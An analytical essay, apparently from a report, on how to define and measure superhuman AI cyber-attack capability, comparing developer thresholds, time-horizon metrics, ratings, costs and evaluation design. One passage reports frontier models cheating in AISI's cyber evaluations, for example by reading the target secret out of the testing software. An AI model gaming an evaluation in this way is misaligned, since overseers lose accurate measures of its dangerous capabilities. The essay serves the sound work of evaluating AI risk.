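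The most demanding definition comes from *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, by Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026). Most of them work for Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that sells AI systems for security work, so they have a commercial interest in making cybersecurity superintelligence seem close. The paper defines the term in two ways that don't quite match. In the abstract, cybersecurity superintelligence exceeds the best human capability "in both speed and strategic reasoning". In the introduction, it surpasses the best humans "across virtually all cyber disciplines", across industries, and under realistic constraints such as partial information and opponents who adapt. Only the first definition requires speed and only the second requires breadth, so a fast, strategically strong system that only attacked websites could meet the first but not the second.

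The introduction's definition is better because it requires the breadth that distinguishes superintelligence from a savant's skill. It is also very hard to test, because the five disciplines and three industries in the introduction make fifteen pairings, each with its own best human, and varying the constraints would add more cases.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues are right that speed and autonomy alone are not enough, but their results don't support their claim that their latest system's reasoning exceeds that of humans. The system maps possible attack routes, uses game theory to calculate good strategies for attacker and defender, and gives the result to a language model as advice. Across 44 practice attacks, the advice raised the success rate from 20.0% to 42.9%, and in contests between attackers and defenders, AI agents with the system beat those without it by two to one. No human expert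 competed in either comparison, so neither shows whether the system meets their own definition.

The definitions differ on nearly every property one might look for:

| Definition | Human comparator | Autonomy | Novelty | Breadth | Reliability | Would an elite human team already qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | None | Yes, in both listed routes | No | No | No rate given | Yes, in skill |
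| Critical, zero-day condition | None | Yes | Unknown flaws, but not new kinds of flaw | "Many" hardened systems | No rate given | A top agency probably would |
| Critical, novel-strategy condition | None | Yes | Yes | No | No rate given | Yes, as Stuxnet suggests |
| Cyber uplift level 1 | None | No | No | No | Only through its effect on harm | Yes, if it hired itself out widely enough |
| HACCA | Ten experienced professionals | Yes | No | All stages, plus self-maintenance | Must last weeks or months | Yes, in skill |
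| "Superhuman" in *Levels of AGI* | Every individual | Graded separately | No | Not for a single task | No rate given | Possibly, since the scale ranks individuals |
| Cybersecurity superintelligence | The best humans | Not sufficient | No | Yes, in the introduction's version | Must hold under realistic constraints | No; at most it would tie |

### Critical without being superhuman, and the reverse

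Developers' thresholds roughly track harm and autonomy, which are separate from superhuman performance, but they differ in how they do so. OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds in terms of autonomy and justifies them by potential harm, while Google's threshold depends only on harm.

Suppose a system, working alone for a year, could do what NSO's engineers did, for phones, browsers and industrial controllers, and failed about as often as skilled people do. It would meet OpenAI's zero-day condition on an ordinary reading of "many", though it would be no better than the specialists in each field. A system that could work out how a compiled program functions better than any human reverse engineer, but couldn't write an exploit, would be superhuman at an important subtask but satisfy neither condition for Critical. It might still reach Google's threshold if attackers who used it did enough additional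 damage.

The zero-day condition covers a wide range of capability. It refers to "many" systems, but OpenAI explains its concern as the consequences of finding and carrying out exploits "for all software". No institution is known to be able to exploit all software, and a system that could do so within weeks would be superhuman by any comparator in use. The Critical range starts at about the level top agencies have already reached and has no upper limit, so a Critical rating shows only that a model has passed the minimum.

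The two kinds of claim also need different amounts of evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter controls on Astra because the company "cannot rule out" that the model was Critical. That standard is reasonable for a precaution, since a few weeks of needless controls do much less harm than a missed danger, but it is far too weak for calling a system superhuman. In 1997, nobody could rule out that Deep Blue was the strongest chess player in the world, but that didn't show that it was.

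### What each kind of threshold is good for

Developers have good reason to prefer thresholds based on harm, because they have to choose safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its critical levels to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous mitigation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes checking at each stage, from training to release, whether the protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. A contest against the world's best hackers would contribute little to those decisions. If a model lets 100,000 mediocre attackers succeed five times as often, the company needs to restrict it whether or not it could beat the best hackers.

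However, such a threshold can move while the model stays the same. If every firm like Calder installed its patches within a day, a model that had been above Google's line might fall below it. That is fine for choosing safeguards, but it makes the threshold a poor measure of the attacker's capability.

A threshold relative to people would mark the point where human experience stops being a guide. Almost everything defenders know about attacks comes from attacks by people. The firm that watches Calder's logs looks for behaviour seen in past human intrusions, and an insurer would price Calder's policy from past losses. OpenAI touches on this when it calls novel operations the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce". As long as an AI system stays within the range of what people have done, it may add to the number of attacks, but the problem is familiar and defenders can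 at least estimate its size.

Such a threshold would be a poor warning, because systems that are merely cheap and adequate could do a great deal of harm before any system reached it. It would matter most for plans that assume human attackers. Google and Anthropic both describe how they protect their models using RAND's security levels, which correspond to increasingly strong attackers. The strongest is a top state making its best effort, and the scale has no level of protection against anything stronger.

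## How can the size of the gap be measured?

The field has no agreed unit for how much stronger an attacker is than a top state, though anyone planning for such attackers would want to know. Researchers have mostly measured a system's hacking ability by how long the tasks it can complete take a skilled person. They could also count the people it replaces, rate it against opponents as chess federations rate players, or calculate what each success costs. All four units work while people can still do the tasks, but human time and headcount stop working once they can't.

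### Length of task

A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research non-profit, developed the measure for software work. Testers give a system many tasks, note how long each takes a skilled person, and fit a curve to the successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes, H is the horizon at a 50% success rate, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t, so going from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds of success as going from ten to twenty.

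Suppose a system has a horizon of three hours, meaning that it succeeds half the time at three-hour tasks, and β is 1. Its horizon falls to 45 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time, and to about nine and a half minutes if it has to succeed 95% of the time. At 24-hour tasks, it succeeds 11% of the time. An attacker who must not alarm the people watching Calder's logs cares about the shortest horizon, while one who can try a thousand similar firms may accept an 11% success rate.

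### What the cyber studies found

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to hacking, using five benchmarks whose tasks would take an expert from half a second to 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the horizon was doubling about every five months.

Peters called this a rough research note and later listed its weaknesses. Each model got one attempt at each task, the human times relied heavily on AI-assisted estimates, and all the longer tasks came from hacking competitions. Competition records give the time of the fastest team, whose members may have worked in parallel. A puzzle that would take an ordinary professional a day might therefore be recorded as taking an hour, which would make the models' horizon look too short. When a reader raised this, Peters agreed it could be a significant reason his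 horizon estimates were so much lower than METR's.

Other human times are too long. *AIRTBench* (2025), a set of puzzles about attacking AI systems, includes one that 82% of the people who tried it solved, taking 41.6 hours on average. Models solved it in about a minute. The human time is over 400 times the six-minute horizon that Peters found for models of the same period. But another puzzle in the set has a human average of 2,440 hours, more than a year of full-time work, so these times probably include hours when people were asleep or at their jobs. A time horizon is hard to interpret without knowing whose times it uses and how they were measured.

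Peters published his follow-up in 2026 through Lyptus Research, an Australian not-for-profit whose origins he describes in *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*. Ten professional hackers helped calibrate the human completion times for 291 tasks. *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, Lyptus's call for participants, offered them paid work on tasks matched to their skills, so the times should reflect people familiar with that kind of task.

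The study used seven benchmarks: CyBench, CyberGym and CVEBench; CyBashBench and NL2Bash, which are mostly short command-line tasks; and InterCode CTF and NYUCTF, which are competition puzzles. The generalist tester Calder might hire would probably be slower than the specialists at many of the tasks.

Clark (2026) quotes the main results in *Import AI 452*. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, or every 5.7 months counting only models released since 2024. The two best models, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines. The best open-weight model in the study, which anyone can download and run, was 5.7 months behind.

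If Peters's six minutes had kept doubling every five months, the horizon would have been about 18 minutes when those two models came out in February 2026. Lyptus found roughly ten times that. Some of the difference may be real progress, but much of it probably comes from more accurate human times and other changes in method. The doubling times agree much better than the horizons do, and the formula may explain why. If every human time in a study is ten times too short, the horizon will also be ten times too short, but the doubling time won't change.

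The horizon also depends on how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) the model may use on a task. Testers usually cap this number. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the Lyptus figures assume two million tokens per task. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Raising the cap alone added about 1.8 doublings, equal to ten months of progress at the recent rate.

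The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run a similar series on its own tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* requires a higher success rate, 80%, and caps each task at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Under these rules, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it cut the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

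AISI then ran short of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being twelve hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. A logistic curve needs some failures to fix its position. If a system succeeds at every task, a horizon of 100 hours fits the results at least as well as one of 20, and 1,000 hours fits at least as well as 100. Without the cap, AISI couldn't calculate horizons at all, so by May 2026 its estimates for the best models depended partly on restricting them.

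AISI could add longer tasks, but timing humans on them takes many hours of expert work. Timing three experts on a 1,000-hour task would take 3,000 hours, about a year and a half of one person's work, for a single point on the curve. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, models would go from 12-hour tasks to 1,000-hour tasks in two and a half years, and the latest models were already ahead of that trend. AISI had few human timings even for its six tasks.

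### Counting people instead of hours

The AI 2027 scenario counts the people a system could replace. Dean defines an AI as having a *hacking horizon* of T if it can solve half of the hacking tasks that take a top professional team of five time T to complete. An AI's number of *top-hacker-equivalents* is the size of the top team it could replace for a given period, completing 95% of the tasks the team could do in that time without taking longer or spending more money.

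For August 2027, Dean forecast a hacking horizon of 400 hours for the leading American company's AI. The conversion to people is

number of people = 5 × T / hours available.

Five people working 400 hours each put in 2,000 person-hours, the same as 250 people working an eight-hour day or ten people working 200 hours. (Dean calls 200 hours a "work week" in one place and a month in another, but it is five 40-hour weeks.) "As good as 250 top hackers for a day" is easier to picture than a point on a logistic curve.

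The conversion contains a mistake, though. The hacking horizon requires 50% success and the equivalents require 95%, but Dean uses the same 2,000 person-hours for both. On the curve above with β at 1, a system with a 50% horizon of 400 hours has a 95% horizon of only 21 hours, which would make it equivalent to 13 people working for a day. With β at 2, where success falls off much more sharply, it would be equivalent to 57 people. Nobody knows the right β for a system that doesn't exist yet, but 250 people is too high on any curve that falls off gradually.

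It also isn't clear that people and hours can be traded for each other. Dean is open about this: large teams lose something and gain something, and the forecast assumes that the effects cancel out. For an exploit chain, this seems wrong. A standard formula in computing, Amdahl's law, gives the time n workers need when a share s of the work consists of steps that have to follow one another:

time for n workers = time for one × (s + (1 − s)/n).

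Suppose a fifth of the work is sequential and a team of five needs 400 hours. One person would then need about 1,111 hours, and 250 people would need 226 hours, rather than the eight they would need if all the work could be divided evenly. No team, however large, could finish in less than 222 hours. For even a very large team to finish within an eight-hour day, the sequential share would have to be below about 0.4%. The share might be close to that for scanning a thousand firms, but not for an exploit chain.

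Extra time can't always replace extra people. In the Operation Triangulation investigation, only an outsider recognised the error-correcting code. Five people without the relevant knowledge might achieve very little with another month. It would be better to report the longest chain of dependent work a system can complete and the number of such jobs it can run at once separately than to multiply them into person-hours.

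A deeper problem is that both units need somebody to have done the task. If nobody has, there is no t to put into the curve. Experts can guess how long they would need, but a guess about something beyond their ability could be wrong by any amount. If people would never succeed, t is infinite, and one success would give a system an infinite horizon whether it was slightly or vastly better than people.

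Dean's figure for December 2027, for example, is a hacking horizon of 200,000 hours, which is a hundred years of full-time work for a team of five. No team has spent that long on one hack, so nobody could check the number. Dean extrapolated it rather than taking it from hacking tests. Dean started from the fastest teams' times on CyBench puzzles, divided them by five because puzzles, unlike real targets, are guaranteed to have a solution, and then extended the trend using an assumed speed-up in AI research. The result may still be useful for a scenario, and Dean uses the same unit to ask how large a lead sabotage would require.

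### Ratings and costs

A rating measures strength against opponents, so nobody has to be timed. In the Elo system used in chess, a player who is D points stronger has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, or ten wins in eleven games. A lead of 800 gives 0.99. The two-to-one margin that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported for AI agents with their system over agents without it amounts to about 120 points.

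One can treat a target as an opponent that wins when an attacker fails to break in. The curve is the same as before, with the opponent's strength in place of human hours. With β at 1, doubling a system's time horizon doubles its odds against every task, which raises its rating by 120 points. The advantage of ratings is that a target's rating comes from the record of who has broken it and who hasn't. If no human can break it, contests between AI systems can still show how hard it is, and easier targets that both people and AI systems sometimes break put the two groups on the same scale.

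That chain of comparisons assumes that strength is one quantity, which is often untrue in hacking. One attacker may be excellent at attacking websites and poor at attacking phones, while another is the reverse, so their relative rating would depend on which targets the organisers chose. A rating is more believable if it covers only one kind of target.

The rating also depends on the rules of the contest. If whoever gets in first wins, a system that does exactly what people do, but in minutes, will win every race and earn a very high rating. To measure anything other than speed, organisers would have to give both sides ample time and score whether they got in at all.

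Cost per success is a simpler measure. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the attacker keeps trying until one succeeds, the average cost per success is c/p. Average time per success can be calculated the same way. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a paper on the game-theory system, compared the baseline agent with one that received the system's advice. Attempts took 16.7 minutes and succeeded 13.3% of the time without the advice, and took 20.2 minutes and succeeded 42.9% of the time with it. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the average time per success fell from 126 minutes to 47. The cost per success fell from $2.71 to $0.12, about a 23-fold reduction. Success became only about three times as likely, so most of the saving must have come from cheaper attempts.

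The value of c depends heavily on which costs it includes. AISI reports that when its engineers used AI models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform, one model found a five-step attack for under £150 in tokens. The whole project used under £1,000 in tokens, which is a fairer figure because nobody knew beforehand which attempts would succeed. Neither figure includes the engineers' salaries.

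Failure can also cost more than the attempt did. If each failure loses the attacker L, because defenders notice and block the servers it came from, the cost per success becomes

(c + (1 − p) × L) / p.

Suppose an AI system's attempts cost $100 each and succeed 10% of the time, while a human team's cost $20,000 each and succeed 80% of the time. If nobody is watching the target and failure costs nothing extra, each success costs an average of $1,000 with the system and $25,000 with the team, so the system is 25 times cheaper. If somebody is watching and each failure loses $5,000 worth of servers and access, the averages are $46,000 and $26,250, so the system is nearly twice as expensive.

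Cost is probably the best of the four units for predicting how many attacks there will be. But it is a poor measure of skill because it changes whenever the price of computing does, so a system could become ten times cheaper to run without being able to break into anything new.

### A test above the human ceiling

Success is much easier to verify in hacking than in most fields where AI might outdo people. Testers can easily check that an exploit works, whereas they would struggle to judge a business strategy better than any human could devise. For example, they can put a random secret on Calder's engineering server and see whether the attacker retrieves it. They don't need to be as good as the attacker, or even to understand the attack at first.

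Evaluators need to check how the attacker got the secret. AISI's July 2026 post *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to AISI's summary. A system that reads the secret out of the testing software has not shown that it can break into the server. Mistakes in the set-up cause a similar problem. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a router error in Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, that let models reach internal services without first breaking into the machines in front of them.

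The targets should be systems that capable people have tried and failed to break. Zero Energy comes close, since AISI planted no route through it. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports second-hand that reviewers from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found no complete route in the design. But reviewing a design is a much weaker test than attacking the finished network for three months, and AISI doesn't appear to have paid any human team to do that. An unclaimed reward is also weak evidence that a system is hard to break, because we don't know who tried or for how long. The human teams need funding, the right specialists and a good reason to win.

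How many teams? If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 failures, this is about 14%. The table also shows what the attempts would cost if each took five people three months at $100,000 per person-year, the rate implied by RAND's figures for OC4.

| Human teams that tried and failed | Highest plausible success rate | Cost of the attempts |
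|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | $0.6 million |
| 20 | 14% | $2.5 million |
| 100 | 3% | $12.5 million |
| 299 | 1% | $37 million |

So 20 failures are far from showing that people can't do something, and they can easily happen by chance. If human teams have a 10% chance of breaking each of 100 targets on each attempt, about 12 targets will survive 20 attempts each, and it would be wrong to conclude that no human could break those 12. Evaluators can avoid this error by choosing targets using one set of teams and then bringing in new teams to compete with the AI system.

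The system's own results carry the same uncertainty. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in all 12 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. If 20 human teams had attempted the same network under the same conditions and all failed, their true success rate could still be as high as 14%. If the network is treated as an opponent, these rates put the system about 219 points above it and the human teams about 317 points below it. The gap would then be at least about 535 points, with roughly 90% confidence because both bounds have to hold. These results couldn't rule out a gap of 2,000 points, since a small test can show that a gap exists far more easily than it can show how wide it is.

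All of this assumes that attempts are independent, but twenty teams trained on the same courses may all miss the same things. Repeated runs of one model are even more alike. The 12 runs measure only how reliably the model breaks this network, and it might fail all 12 times on another. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to add targets than to repeat runs on the same one.

Targets also have to be fresh, because a model's training data may include a published solution or the same flaw in an older version of the software. The organisers would need to build new systems or use current ones, install every available patch on the day, and keep the results secret until both sides have finished. This takes a lot of work, because a target can't be reused once its solution is public. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according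 to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Most existing tests leave out active defenders. In AISI's earlier simulated networks, models were not penalised for setting off alarms, and AISI warned that networks without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. There may be more left to measure in stealth than in any other skill. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports that the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks but 52% on evading detection. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* adds that tests of attack alone leave out how AI helps defenders.

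Adding defenders makes results harder to compare, since a system may beat one security team and lose to another. In a fair test, the same defenders would face human and AI attackers without being told which was which, and the testers would publish what tools and staff the defenders had.

Finally, a win under identical rules doesn't show why the AI system won. If it breaks a target in two days that human teams couldn't break in three months, it might have tried far more approaches, or it might have memorized an obscure manual. A *matched comparison* gives the humans the same time, number of workers, tools or information as the system, to show which of these explains its lead. Time has to be matched by the amount of work done rather than by the clock, because a fast system may do years of human work in two days.

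Each condition needs its own teams, since people who have already attacked a target can't forget what they learned. With 20 teams for the ordinary contest and 20 more for each of three extra conditions, testing one target would cost $10 million at the table's rate, and testing 20 would cost $200 million. The best exploit writers would want more than $100,000 a year. A company selling a hacking product won't pay for such a test, but a government could, since $200 million is a fifth of the maximum budget RAND gives for a single OC5 operation.

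## When is an attacker only faster?

Speed is the easiest of these explanations to test, because testers can always give people more time. An attacker's speed depends on its *serial speed* and on how many copies of the system work at once. Serial speed is how quickly one copy completes steps that must be done in order, while adding copies helps only where the work can be divided. In the matched comparison for speed, testers give people more time or more teammates, change nothing else, and see whether the system's lead disappears.

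The extra time can be enormous. Suppose 50 copies of a system, each working 20 times as fast as a person, attack a target for two days without a break. They do up to 50 × 20 × 48 = 48,000 hours of human work, which would take a team of five nearly five years. If testers give the team three months and it still fails, they haven't ruled out speed as the explanation. A human success is much more informative: if anyone has ever done the task without special information, however slowly, then a system that does it in minutes has shown only speed. (A big enough lead in speed might also let a system work out methods that people would never reach, and then "only faster" would be the wrong description.)

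### The table behind "3,600 times faster"

The best-known speed figures come from *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), which compares the times of an AI agent, also called CAI, with those of the best-performing human on each of 54 hacking puzzles. Alias Robotics built the agent and has a commercial interest in making it look fast.

| Category | CAI's total time | Best humans' total time | Human time ÷ CAI's time |
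|---|---|---|---|
| Forensics | 7 minutes | 4.7 days | 938 |
| Reverse engineering | 9 minutes | 4.8 days | 774 |
| Robotics | 7 minutes | 3.5 days | 741 |
| Web | 9 minutes | 8.7 hours | 56 |
| Miscellaneous | 28 minutes | 10.7 hours | 23 |
| Binary exploitation | 27.6 hours | 21.5 hours | 0.77 |
| Cryptography | 2.7 hours | 1.2 hours | 0.47 |
| All 54 puzzles | 31 hours | 14.8 days | 11 |

The overall ratio of 11 doesn't represent any of the categories, but the bigger problem is that the highest ratios come from a few puzzles. SpookyPass, a reverse-engineering puzzle rated "very easy", accounts for 99.7% of the human time in its category. CAI solved it in 19 seconds, while the human time is four days and twenty hours. That is too long for a very easy puzzle, so the human time probably includes periods when no one was working on it. Without SpookyPass, the ratio for reverse engineering falls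 from 774 to 2.4.

Two more "very easy" puzzles make up 98% of the human time in forensics. Their human times are 199,320 and 199,260 seconds, exactly one minute apart, as one would expect if somebody started after two days and solved both in a couple of minutes, which is about how long CAI took. Another forensics puzzle has an error in the other direction, with a human time of ten seconds, which is barely enough to read the question.

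Removing just those three puzzles cuts the overall ratio from 11 to about 4. Also removing robotics, where the human total is exactly three and a half days and looks like an estimate, cuts it to 1.4. The claim that CAI reduces costs 156-fold has the same flaw, because the researchers calculated the human cost by multiplying the same human times by $48.54 an hour. SpookyPass alone accounts for about a third of that cost.

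CAI's weak results also need careful interpretation. Eleven of the 54 tasks were whole practice computers on Hack The Box, a site where people race to break into such machines. CAI spent 27 hours on these machines but less than four hours on all the categories other than binary exploitation combined, so they must account for at least five-sixths of its "binary exploitation" time. Binary exploitation normally means attacking a compiled program, often by corrupting its memory, but the 0.77 mostly measures how quickly CAI could complete a short chain of steps.

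The comparison is also fairest on the machines, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge, because many people compete to finish them first. The fastest human beat CAI on ten of the eleven machines, and CAI took 2.4 times as long on the median machine. That is still respectable, since CAI was being compared with the first person or team in the world to finish.

The researchers suggest that CAI could have attacked all eleven machines in parallel and finished within 6 hours, "much faster" than the 16 hours the best humans took. But the 16 hours is the sum of the human times on each machine. If people also worked in parallel, they would finish in 6 hours and 16 minutes, the time the slowest of them took. CAI's slowest machine took 5 hours and 56 minutes, so its lead would be 20 minutes rather than 10 hours.

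The researchers also entered CAI in a contest against human teams and other AI systems. It had solved 19 of the 20 puzzles and stood sixth after three hours, when they switched it off. Other teams kept going, and CAI finished in the top 20. So some human teams needed only more time to pass it, though CAI might have solved the last puzzle if left running.

These results date from early 2025 and are a poor guide to the speed of current systems, but the figures still circulate. The 2025 paper says CAI was "up to" 3,600 times faster "in specific tasks". That figure apparently comes from one of the two forensics puzzles, where the ratio was 3,558. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues repeated the claim without either qualification in the abstract of *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*. To their credit, they published the time for each Hack The Box task, which makes these checks possible.

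### Ten minutes against twelve hours

In tests that AISI reported in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, according to Digital Today, a South Korean news site. AISI said a human expert could spend about 12 hours on the same task, which would make GPT-5.5 about 70 times as fast.

The 12-hour figure is uncertain because AISI has few human timings for its longest tasks. But even if a better expert needed only four hours, GPT-5.5 would still be 23 times faster, and its near-perfect record on those tasks suggests that this wasn't a lucky run.

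It is still a clear case of an attacker that is only faster, at least on this task, because an expert given a day and a half catches up completely.

The ratio also doesn't carry over to longer work. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step simulated company network, which nobody was defending, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a ratio of completion times leaves out the seven failures. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026) puts the human time for that network at about 20 hours, less than twice as long as the reverse-engineering task.

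*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) shows the same limitation in a randomised trial of 157 people below expert level, half of whom had access to AI models from 2025. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and people with technical backgrounds 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. On the harder attack chains, almost everyone failed with or without AI. Nobody can calculate a speed-up for a task that neither group finishes, so a trial could find a large speed-up on easy challenges and no change in which systems people can break into.

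### Thirty days, twelve of them waiting

An attacker can start a puzzle when ready and work through it without waiting, but real operations involve a lot of waiting. An attacker targeting Calder Pumps may have to wait for an engineer to open an email, for an administrator to log on, or for office hours, when activity on the network looks normal.

Suppose the operation takes a human team 30 days, of which 18 are thinking and 12 are waiting for things the team can't hurry. Amdahl's law applies here as it does to dividing work among people. If a system thinks k times as fast, the operation takes

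12 + 18/k days.

| Thinking speed compared with people | Length of operation | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 30 days | 1 |
| 2 times | 21 days | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 13.8 days | 2.2 |
| 100 times | 12.2 days | 2.46 |
| Unlimited | 12 days | 2.5 |

A system that thinks a hundred times as fast gets the designs in 12.2 days, and no increase in thinking speed can make the operation more than 2.5 times as fast. Most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase, and going from ten times to a hundred saves only about another day and a half.

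The limit applies to a single operation. A hundred copies of a system can work on a hundred companies at once, so their waiting periods overlap. If each copy thinks a hundred times as fast as a person, the system could complete 100 operations in 12.2 days, while one human team completes one in 30 days. That is about 246 times as many operations per day. The law therefore restricts an attacker who urgently wants Calder's designs much more than one who wants designs from as many firms as possible.

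The limit also assumes that the plan stays the same, but attackers can sometimes redesign it to remove the waiting, as criminals have already done. One gang often breaks into a company and passes the access to another gang, which carries out the extortion. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's security firm Mandiant, found that the median time between break-in and hand-over fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). The gangs achieved this by changing the plan rather than by thinking faster, since the first gang now increasingly installs the second gang's software during the break-in.

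If a better plan cut the waiting at Calder from 12 days to 3, a system thinking a hundred times as fast would finish in 3.2 days, over nine times as fast as the original human team. But people could copy the plan and finish in 21 days. The system's lead over them, a factor of 6.6, would be due to its thinking speed. Removing delays shortens the operation for both, but by a larger proportion for the faster thinker.

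In some operations, the attacker stays inside a network to wait for information that doesn't exist yet. A spy who wants the pump design that Calder will produce next year has to wait for the engineers to produce it. In the espionage cases Mandiant investigated, the intruders had typically been inside for 122 days before anyone noticed.

### The race to use a patch

When a software maker releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find out what the patch fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Speed alone can determine whether an attack succeeds, because the attacker has to act before the target installs the patch.

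Attackers seem to be well ahead. Mandiant's "time to exploit" measures the time from a patch's release to the first exploitation of the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports an average of 63 days in 2018. Kutscher puts the 2025 average at an estimated −7 days, meaning exploitation began on average a week before the patch was released.

A negative average can't show how quickly attackers turn patches into exploits, because it includes attacks that happened before a patch existed. Attacks that use a zero-day lower the average no matter how long the attackers took to find it. The average of −7 days is therefore better evidence of more zero-day use than of faster patch analysis. It isn't good evidence about AI either, since Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

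Defenders, meanwhile, have become slower to patch. CyberScoop reports that in Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, the median time to fully patch a vulnerability was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be used by attackers, down from 38%. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities.

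Extra speed can turn a failed attack into a successful one only against defenders who patch fairly quickly. Suppose people need ten days to turn a patch into an exploit and an AI system needs one (both numbers are invented). If Calder's administrator takes the median 43 days to install the patch, human attackers have 33 days to use their exploit and the AI system has 42. That is about a quarter more time, but either is ample. If Calder patches in three days, human attackers have no time and the AI system has two days.

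Some defenders will soon have to patch much faster. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* describes a June 2026 directive from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, that requires federal civilian agencies to fix certain flaws within three days. The software company Automox says the previous deadlines were about two weeks, and that CISA's stated reason for the change is that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. With the same invented numbers, a two-week deadline leaves human attackers four days and the AI system thirteen, while a three-day deadline leaves the system two days and human attackers none.

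### The race to spread

A second race begins once an attacker controls one machine. *Breakout time* is the time between getting into that machine and moving to another. If the defenders disconnect the first machine before the attacker moves, the attacker has gained access to only that machine.

CrowdStrike (2026), which sells software for detecting intrusions, found that criminals' average breakout time fell to 29 minutes in 2025. It describes this as a 65% increase in speed, which implies about 48 minutes the year before. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that in another intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of entry.

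Nobody can study an unfamiliar network and decide where to go next in 27 seconds, so an attacker who moved that fast had almost certainly automated the step beforehand. Ordinary software can already be that fast when the network looks as its author expected. An AI agent could be similarly fast on networks that nobody had written a script for, which would lower the average time more than the record. Network delays partly determine how much lower the record can go.

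Most victims notice intruders too slowly for the attacker's speed to matter. Among the intrusions that Mandiant investigated, the median time before anyone noticed the attacker was 14 days, up from 11. If Calder takes two weeks to notice an intruder, cutting the breakout time from 29 minutes to zero saves the attacker only about 0.14% of that time. Speed does matter if the firm that watches Calder's logs can disconnect a laptop within ten minutes of a break-in, because it can then stop an attacker who needs 29 minutes but not one who needs five.

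Many copies help here even if each is no faster than a person. Suppose the firm has five analysts, each alarm takes one of them 20 minutes, and the firm watches 200 companies like Calder. If 200 copies of an AI agent break into all of them at the same moment, each analyst has 40 alarms and reaches the last after more than 13 hours. Even if the agents took 29 minutes to spread, the criminals' average, they would beat the analysts at nearly every company. This still counts as only a faster attacker because a gang with 200 competent people could do the same, though few gangs have that many.

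## When is an attacker only better informed?

Knowledge can replace skill. An attacker who has bought an administrator's password can log on to Calder's directory server and have the pump designs the same afternoon. Without the password, the best exploit writer in the world might need weeks. Real attackers often use credentials this way. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) quotes Verizon's figures on how breaches begin. Intruders abused credentials in 22% of cases, exploited a vulnerability in 20% and used phishing in 16%. In the cases Mandiant investigated, exploits were the most common way in, at 33%.

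An AI system that beats human attackers may have won only because it knew more. The information-matched comparison tests this by giving the human attackers the same material as the system.

### Public knowledge and inside knowledge

*General knowledge* consists of published vulnerabilities, manuals and techniques, covering a combination of specialities that no one person has. *Knowledge of the target* includes the source code of Calder's login software, the layout of its network, its staff's passwords, and unpublished vulnerabilities in its systems.

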